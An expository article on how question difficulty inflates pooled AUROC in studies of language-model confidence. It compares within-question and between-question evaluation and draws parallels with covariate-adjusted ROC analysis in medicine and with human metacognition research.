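# Question difficulty and the measurement of whether a language model knows it is wrong

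## What it means for confidence to track accuracy

Confidence estimation assigns each of a language model's outputs a number that estimates how likely it is to be correct. Models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the text alone is a poor guide to correctness. A good estimate would help people decide which outputs to use, which to pass to a human, and which to discard and regenerate. Researchers have proposed many such estimates, and they usually judge them by whether confidence is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong.

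Suppose a model adds two small numbers correctly and reports 95% confidence, then answers a mathematical olympiad problem incorrectly and reports 40%. Its confidence was higher on the correct answer, but there are two possible explanations. The model may have detected an error in its olympiad solution, or it may have detected only that the question was an olympiad problem. In the second case, a person who had read both questions but neither answer could have given the same percentages. This example does not show which explanation is right, and a thousand more of the same kind would not either.

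### Reading confidence off a model

The simplest confidence signal is a probability stated by the model. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use a typical prompt that asks the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. This works with any model that accepts text, including those whose internals outsiders can't inspect. But the numbers often cluster at the top of the scale. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a preprint on small open models, only 3 to 13% of responses fell below the ceiling.

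A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Researchers calculate a response probability from these token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, they can use the probability of the letter the model chose. For longer answers, Kim and Kang take the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so that an answer doesn't score lower just for being longer. For example, two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 give √0.36, or 0.6.

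Measuring P(True) takes a second query. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show the model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". The proposed answer is usually one the same model has just produced.

Researchers can measure a model's confidence without a self-report or access to its probabilities by sampling, say, twenty answers to one question with some randomness and counting how many agree. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give an example where this works and one where it misleads. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model answers "acetaminophen" 18 times out of 20, which gives a sensible agreement score of 0.9. Asked for any over-the-counter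 headache drug, it is again right 18 times, but six answers name acetaminophen and twelve ibuprofen, so the score for acetaminophen drops to 0.3 and the model looks unsure because it knows two good answers.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced, measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. The procedure has three steps. Sample several answers to a question *q*; group those that imply each other, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one meaning; then add up the probabilities within each group *c* and compute the entropy of the result:

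$$\mathrm{SE}(q) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid q)\,\log p(c \mid q)$$

Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over these three answers is 0.94. The first two mean the same thing, so grouping answers by meaning gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.33. The lower figure better describes a model that has more or less settled on Paris.

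A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is correct from its hidden states, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers train the probe on hidden states from examples marked right or wrong. The probe reads these numbers directly, so it can find information that the model never puts into words, and its success does not show that the model uses that information.

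### Signals of a question and signals of an attempt

An attempt is one sampled response to a question. Some signals have the same value for every attempt at a question, so they cannot be higher for good answers to that question than for bad ones. Semantic entropy is one such signal, because it summarises a whole batch of answers in one number. Another is P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", which Kadavath and colleagues trained models to produce from the question alone, before any answer exists. A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt also gives every attempt the same value.

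Stated confidence (when the model gives it along with an answer), response probability, P(True) and a probe that reads the hidden states partway through a solution all score a particular attempt. Wang and colleagues divide the methods they compare in much the same way, grouping entropies with the question and stated confidence, agreement and sequence probability with the answer. Agreement fits less neatly because it scores only the final answer. Two attempts that reach the same answer by different reasoning get the same score, and a common wrong answer outscores a rare right one.

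A confidence signal taken from a particular attempt can differ between a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, but whether it is higher for the right one has to be tested. If a model wrote "40%" after every olympiad solution, right or wrong, its confidence would depend only on the question, even though it was reported for each attempt.

### Calibration, Brier score and AUROC

Confidence is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that eight of every ten attempts at 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes miscalibration as one number. It is computed by grouping attempts into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of attempts in each bin. If seven of ten attempts at 90% confidence are correct and six of ten at 60% are correct, the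 gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1.

A model that is right half the time and reports 50% on every question has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. For this reason, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibration Is Not Enough* that ECE is not a proper scoring rule, meaning a measure that only the true probabilities can minimise. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The sum and the olympiad problem contribute (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16, for a Brier score of about 0.08. Lower is better, and reporting 50% on every question always scores 0.25.

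AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt in which the correct attempt has the higher score, with ties counting as half. For example, if two correct attempts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.3, only the pair of 0.6 and 0.7 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. The small open models with saturated stated confidence had AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683 because most of their pairs were tied at the maximum score.

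Confidence scores can rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, imagine a model that gives 0.9 to every correct response and 0.8 to every incorrect one. Its AUROC is 1, but if half its responses are wrong, its ECE is 0.45. Rescaling the scores could fix the calibration without changing the AUROC, so AUROC is the more natural measure of whether a signal holds any information about correctness.

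Even so, a signal's AUROC depends on how the signal is measured. Kim and Kang kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the text before each answer when they measured its token probabilities. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROC of the token probabilities was 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Stated confidence for the same answers had an AUROC of 0.702, so whether it looked better or worse than token probabilities depended on which text came before the answer.

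### One attempt per question

In the usual experiment, researchers have a model answer each question in a dataset once, record a confidence signal with each answer, mark the answers against the known correct ones, and compute ECE or AUROC over the whole set. Plaut and colleagues did this for 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, so a second run would have returned the same answer. Kim and Kang also used one greedy answer per question, with 734 to 1,155 questions in each setting.

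Testing a signal on one attempt per question takes little compute and is a sensible way to find out whether the signal is useful across a workload. But AUROC compares right attempts with wrong ones, and with one attempt per question, every such comparison is between two different questions. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) observes that difficulty alone can then produce any AUROC a study might report.

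Sampling several attempts at each question does not remove the effect of question difficulty if the analysis pools answers across questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a single-author preprint, trained a probe on the hidden states of a small open model 48 tokens into its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. The probe predicted eventual correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, over 412 answers to 165 questions. AUROC compares correct answers with incorrect ones, and many of those pairs came from different questions, so differences in difficulty could account for some of the score. The preprint goes on to test this explanation, which most reports of such figures do not.

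The paper that set the terms for much of this work is the one by Kadavath and colleagues, a group at the AI company Anthropic. They studied models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant, and measured three things. The first was calibration on multiple-choice questions. With lettered options in view, the largest models put probabilities on the options that matched how often those options were correct. (The result does not carry over to chat models, which Plaut and colleagues found to be consistently overconfident.)

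The second was P(True), which they tested on sampled answers to trivia, arithmetic, word-completion, mathematics and coding tasks. For the 52-billion-parameter model, answers with P(True) above one half were correct far more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgement, mainly on tasks with short answers.

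The third was P(IK). The model answered each trivia question 30 times and was then trained to predict the share it got right, so 20 correct answers gave a target of two thirds. On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the model mostly got right from those it mostly got wrong with an AUROC of 0.864. The same model, trained only on trivia, reached just 0.624 on grade-school mathematics problems.

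These findings are real, and the "mostly" in the title is fair. But P(IK) is predicted from the question alone, and the P(True) scores are calculated on samples pooled across a whole dataset. A model that could recognise hard questions but could not judge its own answers could therefore have scored above chance on both.

### Three claims

The phrase "the model knows when it is wrong" can mean at least three things:

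1. Confidence predicts accuracy across a set of questions.
2. The model knows something about its own limits that the question's general difficulty does not reveal.
3. The model can tell that this attempt is wrong.

Here, "knows" and "can tell" mean only that some signal read from the model contains the information. Each successive claim attributes more to the model, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. For example, confidence could be ten points higher on right attempts than on wrong ones at every question, yet have a higher baseline on hard questions than on easy ones. That would satisfy claim 3 but might well make claim 1 false.

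A pooled AUROC reliably above 0.5 establishes claim 1, regardless of why the signal works. That is enough for some purposes. For example, someone who wants to send the harder questions in a batch to a more expensive model can use a signal that tracks only difficulty.

Claim 2 depends on two senses of difficulty. A question can be hard for a particular model, meaning that model usually gets it wrong, or hard in general, meaning most models or people do. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measures general difficulty as the share of a group of models that answer incorrectly, excluding the model whose confidence is being studied. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, one model's semantic entropy had a rank correlation of about 0.51 with the failure rate of the others. Among problems the model had answered correctly, the correlation was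 still 0.44. So a good part of what seems to be a model's private uncertainty is information about how hard the question is for models in general.

Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that a model trained to produce P(IK) might be learning how hard a question is in general. To test this, they compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data, on trivia questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave a higher average P(IK) to the questions it could answer. Model A averaged 0.463 on those and 0.408 on B's, while model B averaged 0.477 on its own and 0.409 on A's. If P(IK) reflected only general difficulty, both models would have given the higher average to the same group. This is decent evidence for claim 2, but the effect is small, around six percentage points. The researchers also trained each model to predict both its own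 successes and the other's. Starting from B rather than A improved predictions of B's successes (an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846), but the choice of starting model made no difference for A's.

None of this addresses claim 3. Model A could accurately identify which topics its training covered and still be unable to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones within a topic, or within a single question. People usually mean claim 3 when they ask for a model's confidence in *an answer*. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the quantity they seek as P(correct | task, output), the probability of being correct given both the task and the particular output. Choosing the best of several answers to one question depends on the output, since the task is the same for all of them.

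*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the two abilities separately, one by comparing questions and the other by comparing right and wrong responses to the same question. For the olympiad problem, the second comparison requires the model to make many attempts. Suppose five of twenty attempts succeed. Claim 3 predicts that confidence will tend to be higher on those five than on the other fifteen. If it stays around 40% on all twenty, it may reflect the problem's difficulty, but it doesn't distinguish the right responses from the wrong ones.

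## How difficulty alone can make confidence look informative

Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then answers a hard question ten times and gets one right. Its confidence is 1 on every attempt at the easy question and 0 on every attempt at the hard one. Zhou and colleagues use this example to show that a signal can score well overall and still be useless for choosing between two attempts at the same question.

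There are ten right attempts and ten wrong ones, which make 100 right-wrong pairs:

| | Wrong attempt at the easy question (1) | Wrong attempts at the hard question (9) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right attempts at the easy question (9)** | 9 pairs, tied | 81 pairs, right attempt higher |
| **Right attempt at the hard question (1)** | 1 pair, right attempt lower | 9 pairs, tied |

Ties count half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90. The 18 tied pairs are the pairs of attempts at the same question, so the within-question AUROC is 0.50, which is chance. For the other 82 pairs, the between-question AUROC is 81/82, or about 0.99.

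The model's confidence does not help distinguish a right attempt at the hard question from a wrong one. Someone who saw only the 0.90 might wrongly conclude that the model can usually spot its own mistakes.

Calibration doesn't expose the problem. Changing the scores from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1 preserves their order, so every AUROC stays the same. Now nine of the ten attempts at 90% confidence are right and one of the ten at 10% is right, so the ECE is zero. The Brier score is 0.09, far better than the 0.25 for a constant confidence of 50%.

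### A signal that is backwards at every question

If we lower the confidence of every right attempt by 0.01, the right attempts at the easy question score 0.89 and the wrong one 0.90, while the right attempt at the hard question scores 0.09 and the wrong ones 0.10. Within each question, every wrong attempt now has higher confidence than every right one, so the within-question AUROC is 0. The pooled AUROC is 0.81, because the 81 pairs that the signal ordered correctly before are still in the right order, at 0.89 against 0.10. The Brier score rises only from 0.090 to 0.092.

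This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses in the combined data. Average confidence is 0.81 on the right attempts and 0.18 on the wrong ones, even though within each question confidence is lower on the right attempts than on the wrong ones. This happens because most of the right attempts are at the easy question, where the model's confidence is high whether it is right or wrong.

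A standard measure of difficulty, the leave-one-out pass rate, has the same effect as the example. It scores each attempt by the fraction of the question's other attempts that were right, so the attempt's own outcome isn't used. At the easy question, a right attempt has eight right attempts among the other nine and scores 8/9, while the wrong attempt has nine out of nine and scores 1. At the hard question, the right attempt scores 0 and the wrong ones score 1/9. Every right attempt scores lower than every wrong attempt at the same question, but the pooled AUROC is again 0.81. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* notes that the within-question AUROC of this score is always 0 for purely mechanical reasons. The reference value for a signal with no information about the attempt is still 0.5.

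### The mix of questions

Pooled AUROC also depends on which questions are in the dataset. If the scores are again 1 and 0, but the model gets six of ten attempts right on the easy question and four of ten on the hard one, then 36 pairs are in the right order, 16 are in the wrong order and 48 are tied, so the pooled AUROC falls to 0.60. In general, if the pass rates are *p* and 1 − *p*, the share of pairs in the right order is *p*² and the share of ties is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the pooled AUROC is *p*.

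The signal is no worse than it was; the only change is that the two questions are closer in difficulty. It still ranks the easier question above the harder one and still has no information about individual attempts. Zhou and colleagues measure the ranking of questions separately. They take pairs of questions with different pass rates and compute the share in which the question with the higher pass rate also has the higher average confidence. That share is 1 in both versions of the example.

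A pooled AUROC of 0.90 on one benchmark and 0.60 on another doesn't show that a model is better at recognizing its own errors in the first benchmark's domain. Mixing arithmetic drills with olympiad problems raises the AUROC of any signal that tracks difficulty, and filtering a dataset to questions of middling difficulty lowers it. A researcher could raise the figure by adding trivial and impossible questions, as long as the model's confidence is high on the trivial ones and low on the impossible ones.

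### Splitting pooled AUROC in two

The relationship between the three AUROCs is simple to derive. Pooled AUROC is an average over all right-wrong pairs, each of which counts as 1, ½ or 0. Some pairs come from a single question and the rest from two different ones, and the overall average is the average of those two groups, weighted by their sizes. If *w* is the share of pairs that come from a single question, then

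$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1 - w) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* uses this identity to explain why pooled figures can mislead. In the original example, *w* is 18/100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90. In the backwards version, the first term drops to 0, which lowers the pooled AUROC to 0.81. If confidence had been slightly higher on every right attempt, the first term would have been 0.18 and the pooled AUROC 0.99.

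With only two questions, *w* is fairly large. To see what happens in a real dataset, suppose there are *Q* questions with *k* attempts each, and let *p<sub>q</sub>* be the share of attempts at question *q* that are right. That question has *kp<sub>q</sub>* right attempts and *k*(1 − *p<sub>q</sub>*) wrong ones, so it contributes *k*²*p<sub>q</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>q</sub>*) same-question pairs. If *p̄* is the average pass rate, the whole dataset has *Qkp̄* right attempts and *Qk*(1 − *p̄*) wrong ones. Dividing the same-question pairs by all pairs gives

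$$w = \frac{\sum_q k^2\, p_q(1-p_q)}{Qk\bar p \times Qk(1-\bar p)} = \frac{\text{mean of } p_q(1-p_q)}{Q\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

In the example, this is 0.09/(2 × 0.25), or 0.18. The mean of *p<sub>q</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>q</sub>*) is never larger than *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), so *w* is at most 1/*Q*. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, at most one pair in a thousand compares two attempts at the same question.

Sampling more attempts per question hardly helps, because *k* cancels. Going from ten attempts to a hundred gives about a hundred times as many pairs, both within the same question and across different questions. The number of attempts matters only when it is very small. With one attempt, every *p<sub>q</sub>* is 0 or 1, so *w* is 0. With a few attempts, the observed *p<sub>q</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>q</sub>*) is on average (*k* − 1)/*k* of its true value, so *w* is roughly half its limit with two attempts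 and nine tenths with ten.

There can be much to explain within questions even when *w* is small. If we code each right attempt as 1 and each wrong one as 0, the variance of these outcomes is *p̄*(1 − *p̄*). This is the sum of the between-question variance, which is the variance of the pass rates, and the within-question variance, which is the mean of *p<sub>q</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>q</sub>*). In the original example the split is 0.25 = 0.16 + 0.09, so 64% of the variance is between questions. The remaining 0.09 is also the Brier score from earlier, because the best a question-only score can do is equal each question's pass rate. With pass rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the split is 0.25 = 0.01 + 0.24, so 96% of the variance is within questions.

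*w* is therefore the within-question share of the variance divided by the number of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, half with a pass rate of 0.6 and half with 0.4. Almost all the variation in outcomes is between attempts at the same question, yet fewer than 0.1% of the right-wrong pairs come from the same question.

### What a high pooled figure could still show

Pooled AUROC can still respond to information about individual attempts. Suppose there are 1,000 questions, half with a pass rate of 0.9 and half with 0.1, and the model's confidence on each question equals its pass rate. The pooled AUROC is 0.90. Adding 0.01 to the confidence of every correct attempt raises it to 0.99, even though *w* is tiny. Nearly all the gain comes from pairs of different questions, because a correct attempt at one easy question now has higher confidence than a wrong attempt at another easy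 question. Between-question AUROC can therefore reflect difficulty, knowledge of the attempt, or both, and its value alone isn't enough to tell which.

A pooled AUROC would prove that confidence carries attempt-level information if it exceeded the highest AUROC a question-only score could reach on the same data. In this example that limit is 0.90, so an AUROC of 0.99 would be proof. But the limit comes from ranking questions by their true pass rates, and estimating pass rates takes repeated attempts. With one attempt per question, a researcher can't rule out that every pass rate is 0 or 1, in which case the limit is 1.

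Estimates of the limit on real data are high. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* applied the leave-one-out pass rate to 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 91,573 mathematics problems, and got an AUROC of 0.873. For most of those problems the score rests on only one other attempt, so better estimates of difficulty would probably give a higher AUROC. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each, the AUROC was 0.917. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) studied agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) and found that a score based only on task difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.5. A confidence signal on the same data would have to beat these pooled AUROCs before its own showed anything about individual attempts.

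*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tries to isolate difficulty in another way, by replacing every confidence score with the average for its task. All comparisons within a task then tie, so only differences between tasks can move the AUROC away from 0.5. This check is useful, but it doesn't isolate difficulty completely. A perfect signal, which scores each right attempt 1 and each wrong attempt 0, would average 0.9 on the easy question and 0.1 on the hard one. A signal that tracks only difficulty would have the same scores, so averaging removes the information that distinguishes the two.

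### Pooling datasets and models

The two groups in the example could also be two datasets, one easy and one hard, or a strong and a weak model attempting the same question. The same 100 pairs would give the same pooled AUROC of 0.90, even if the score only identified the dataset or the model.

Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, show how large this effect can be. They were predicting the difficulty of tasks rather than measuring confidence, but earlier work on the same problem had judged predictions by AUROC, and they wanted to know whether that was sensible. Their data record the successes and failures of 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They fitted a Rasch model, which comes from educational testing and gives each agent *a* an ability *θ<sub>a</sub>* and each task *t* a difficulty *β<sub>t</sub>*. The probability that the agent succeeds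 depends only on the difference:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_a - \beta_t)}}$$

To test a set of predicted difficulties, they score each attempt by the agent's ability minus the predicted difficulty of the task. The AUROC is then the probability that a successful attempt, by agent *a* on task *t*, scores higher than a failed attempt by agent *a′* on task *t′*:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\theta_a - \hat\beta_t > \theta_{a'} - \hat\beta_{t'})$$

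If every task has the same predicted difficulty, the two *β̂* terms cancel, leaving the probability that the successful attempt came from the abler agent. This prediction uses no information about tasks, yet its AUROC was 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.806, although these averages can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. The fitted difficulties themselves reached 0.937. Knowing which agent made the attempt therefore accounted for about half of the gap between chance and the best available score, and knowing both the agent and the benchmark accounted for about 70%.

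Krsteski and Meyer responded by standardising difficulty within each benchmark and measuring each predictor's rank correlation with the standardised score. Their best predictor reached a correlation of 0.399 when it could learn from other tasks in the same benchmark, and 0.225 on benchmarks it had not seen. The signal is real, but much weaker than an AUROC above 0.8 would suggest.

Pooling can also change which method looks best. Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, tested confidence signals on a benchmark with four subsets, covering audio, images and two kinds of question that combine them. Accuracy ranged from roughly 0.4 on the hardest subset to over 0.8 on the easiest. One signal, Semantic Volume, measures how widely a model's sampled answers are spread. Another measures how closely the model's reasoning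 matches the audio and images in the question. On answers from a Gemini model, Semantic Volume had the higher AUROC when they pooled the subsets, at 0.637 against 0.612. When they computed AUROC in each subset and averaged the results, it had the lower score, at 0.602 against 0.610.

The researchers' explanation is that the spread of answers happened to vary with the difficulty of the subset. They found the same pattern with stated confidence. On answers from MiniCPM-o, an open model, one method of asking for a probability had a pooled AUROC of 0.698 and a subset average of 0.656, because the model stated higher confidence on the subsets where it did better. The choice between pooled results and subset averages also affected which parts of the researchers' own method seemed to matter. The scores that compare the reasoning with the audio and images did better alone than the scores for the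 reasoning's internal coherence in the pooled results, but worse in the subset averages.

Some of these reversals may be noise, since the strongest methods differ by only about 0.01 and the choice of test questions has a larger effect than that. The drop of 0.04 for stated confidence is harder to attribute to noise. But averaging over subsets removes only the differences between them, and each method scored one answer per question, so differences in difficulty within a subset could still affect the results.

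### The same problem in medical testing

Medical statisticians have studied this problem. Prostate-specific antigen (PSA) is a protein in the blood that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. Men with the cancer tend to be older than men without it, and older men tend to have more PSA whether or not they have cancer. Comparing all the men with cancer to all the men without it therefore counts differences due to age as evidence that PSA detects cancer. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, use this example to argue for comparing men of the same age, and they call age a covariate. For a language model, the covariate is the question, confidence takes the place of the PSA level, and right and wrong attempts take the place of men with and without cancer.

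AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of cases that a test detects against the share of healthy people it wrongly flags as the threshold for a positive result varies. To adjust the curve for age, Janes and Pepe compare each case only with healthy people of the same age and compute the share of them with a lower test result. The average of these shares over all cases is the area under the adjusted curve, or the probability that a case has a higher result than a healthy person of the same age. The same method applies to a model's confidence, with questions in place of ages, right attempts in place of cases and wrong attempts in place of healthy people. It gives a within-question AUROC that weights each question by its number of right attempts. This AUROC is 0.5 for the two questions at the start.

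Pooling can make a test look better or worse than it is. *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis* (Janes, Longton and Pepe, 2009) simulates a test that works equally well at two medical centres but gives higher readings at one of them. When 83% of the people at the centre with higher readings have the disease, compared with 36% at the other, the pooled curve is too optimistic. When the share is 50% at both centres, the pooled curve is too pessimistic.

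The second case is easy to reproduce with questions. Suppose a model gets five of ten attempts right at each of two questions. At one, its confidence is 0.9 on right attempts and 0.7 on wrong ones, and at the other it is 0.5 and 0.3. Within each question, confidence separates right from wrong attempts perfectly. But when the questions are pooled, a right attempt at 0.5 ranks below a wrong attempt at 0.7 in 25 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The same problem can arise in a dataset balanced to remove difficulty, with as many right attempts as wrong ones at each question. Balancing reduces every question-only score to 0.5, but pooling the balanced data can then hide a real ability to judge attempts. Janes and Pepe similarly warn that studies that match healthy people to patients by age must still adjust for age in the analysis.

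They also distinguish adjustment from incremental value, which is how much better age and the test together predict disease than age alone. A test can do well by one standard and badly by the other. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* uses two controls that can disagree in the same way: one adds a signal to a question-only baseline, and the other compares attempts at the same question. A signal could rank the attempts at each question well and still add little to the baseline if difficulty already explains most of the outcomes.

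The adjusted area suits language models better than medicine in one respect. A model's confidence is often used to choose between two attempts at the same question, and the adjusted area measures how well confidence guides that choice. Janes and colleagues doubt the measure's clinical relevance because no doctor has to decide which of two patients of the same age has the disease.

A signal can still be informative after adjustment for difficulty. Zhang and colleagues restricted AUROC to pairs of attempts whose questions had the same difficulty score, across nine benchmarks and four models. Stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74, and their own estimator reached 0.79. The estimator's lead over stated confidence shrank from 0.08 on all attempts to 0.05 on these pairs, so difficulty accounted for less than half of the lead. The 0.74 is not a within-question AUROC, because a pair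 could still join different questions, and two questions with the same score may not be equally hard for the model being tested.

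## What studies of human confidence found

Psychologists were measuring people's confidence in their answers long before anyone measured it in language models, and their results have the same problem. In a typical experiment in metacognition, the study of how people judge their own knowledge and performance, each participant answers each question once and rates their confidence in the answer. A participant's right and wrong answers therefore always come from different questions, as they do on a benchmark with one attempt per question.

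A common measure of whether right answers get higher ratings is the gamma correlation, *G*. If the right answer has the higher rating in *C* pairs and the lower rating in *D* pairs, then

$$G = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Gamma (*G*) runs from −1 to 1, and chance is 0. It ignores ties, so 0.5*G* + 0.5 is the share of untied pairs in the right order. For example, a gamma of 0.4 means that 70% of untied pairs are in the right order. AUROC includes ties, so many ties bring it closer to chance than 0.5*G* + 0.5.

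### Feeling of knowing and item difficulty

People who can't recall the capital of Chile may still feel that they would recognise it in a list. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) tested how much this feeling reveals beyond what an outsider could guess. They gave 168 students general-knowledge questions until each had missed at least a dozen. The students ranked the missed questions by how likely they were to recognise the answers, and were then tested on them. Some chose from four or eight options, while others relearned the answers or tried to identify them from brief flashes on a screen.

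The researchers compared each student's ranking with two others. One ordered the questions by difficulty, measured as the share of people in an earlier study who had recalled each answer. The other ordered them by the average feeling of knowing among people who had failed to recall the answer.

| Predictor of a student's test results | Average gamma | Share of untied pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
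| Difficulty for other people | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| The student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Other people's feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 0.56 |

The findings of Nelson and colleagues therefore imply that a stranger who knew how often other people answered each question correctly could predict a student's results better than the student could. This advantage was clear only when students chose from a list of options, and it disappeared when they relearned the answers.

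The result doesn't rule out privileged access, which here means information about yourself that other people don't happen to have, such as whether you took geography at school. The students' own feelings predicted their results better than other people's feelings did. Among pairs of questions of similar difficulty, the students' own rankings had a gamma of 0.34, while the small remaining differences in difficulty had a gamma of 0.08. Difficulty also had a gamma of 0.28 on questions that a student had ranked as equal, so each predictor had information that the other lacked.

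When the researchers repeated some of the comparisons, students gave the same answer 83% of the time, and most reversals were between questions they had ranked as equal or next to each other. This suggests they were using some stable source of information rather than just guessing, but it was less useful than difficulty. Their feelings of knowing agreed more with other people's feelings, at 0.41, than with their own test results.

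This tests the second of the three claims about models, the one about knowing one's own limits. The students passed the test, though a question-only baseline did better than they did overall. Kadavath and colleagues found something similar when they compared two models. Neither study provides evidence about the third claim, because a feeling of knowing, like P(IK), comes before the answer.

### Mixing easy and hard conditions

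In *Accuracy and Confidence in Person Identification*, Lindsay, Read and Sharma (1998) found that eyewitnesses' confidence correlated strongly with their accuracy when witnessing conditions, and so the difficulty of identifying the suspect, varied widely. They had predicted this, reasoning that a good view of a suspect makes a witness both more accurate and more confident.

*Witnessing-condition Heterogeneity and Witnesses' Versus Investigators' Confidence* (Lindsay, Nilsen and Read, 2000) compared witnesses' confidence with that of the people who interviewed them. In each of 144 pairs of students, one watched a person on video under good or poor conditions, and the other interviewed that witness and ran a photo lineup. Both then rated their confidence in the identification. The investigators could tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones to some extent, but the witnesses' own ratings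 predicted accuracy better, and adding the investigators' ratings did not improve the prediction. Confidence again correlated substantially with accuracy when the researchers combined the two viewing conditions.

If a witness's confidence reflects only how good their view was, its usefulness depends on what the listener already knows. Views of real crimes vary a great deal, and a police officer may not know how well a particular witness could see, so the confidence is still informative. It is less informative to a jury that has already heard that the street was dark and the suspect was fifty metres away. Similarly, a language model's user usually has the question in front of them and may be able to see that it is hard.

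A weak correlation between confidence and accuracy can also have causes other than difficulty. Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that pessimism about eyewitness confidence was reasonable when police commonly used questionable identification procedures. They ask how informative confidence is under better procedures, such as fair lineups and ratings taken immediately.

*How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) explains how mixed difficulty inflates a score. For example, people might have to find a pattern on a screen that is invisible in half the trials and obvious in the other half. They guess when it is invisible and are right 50% of the time, and they are always right when it is obvious. They can easily tell the two kinds of trial apart, so they give low confidence to the first and high confidence to the second. Out of 100 trials, they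 get 50 right with high confidence, 25 right with low confidence, and 25 wrong with low confidence. The AUROC is (50 + 25/2)/75, or 0.83, even though they cannot tell which of their guesses were correct.

Rahnev and Fleming found evidence in a less extreme case by reanalysing an experiment in which 31 people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast and rated their confidence on a six-point scale. The computer kept accuracy near 71% by adjusting the contrast throughout. Researchers use this method to give everyone a task of equal difficulty, but it also means each person sees a range of contrasts. Rahnev and Fleming computed AUROC for the contrast each person saw most often and then for all 500 trials. AUROC was 0.034 higher across all the trials, although people were no better at the task. The difference remained when both calculations used the same number of trials.

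An increase of 0.034 is small, but the procedure keeps the contrasts fairly close together, and benchmark questions can vary far more in difficulty. The inflation was greater for people who had seen more varied contrasts, with a correlation of 0.43. The same people also had lower scores at a single contrast, which weakens this evidence because subtracting a lower score gives a larger difference.

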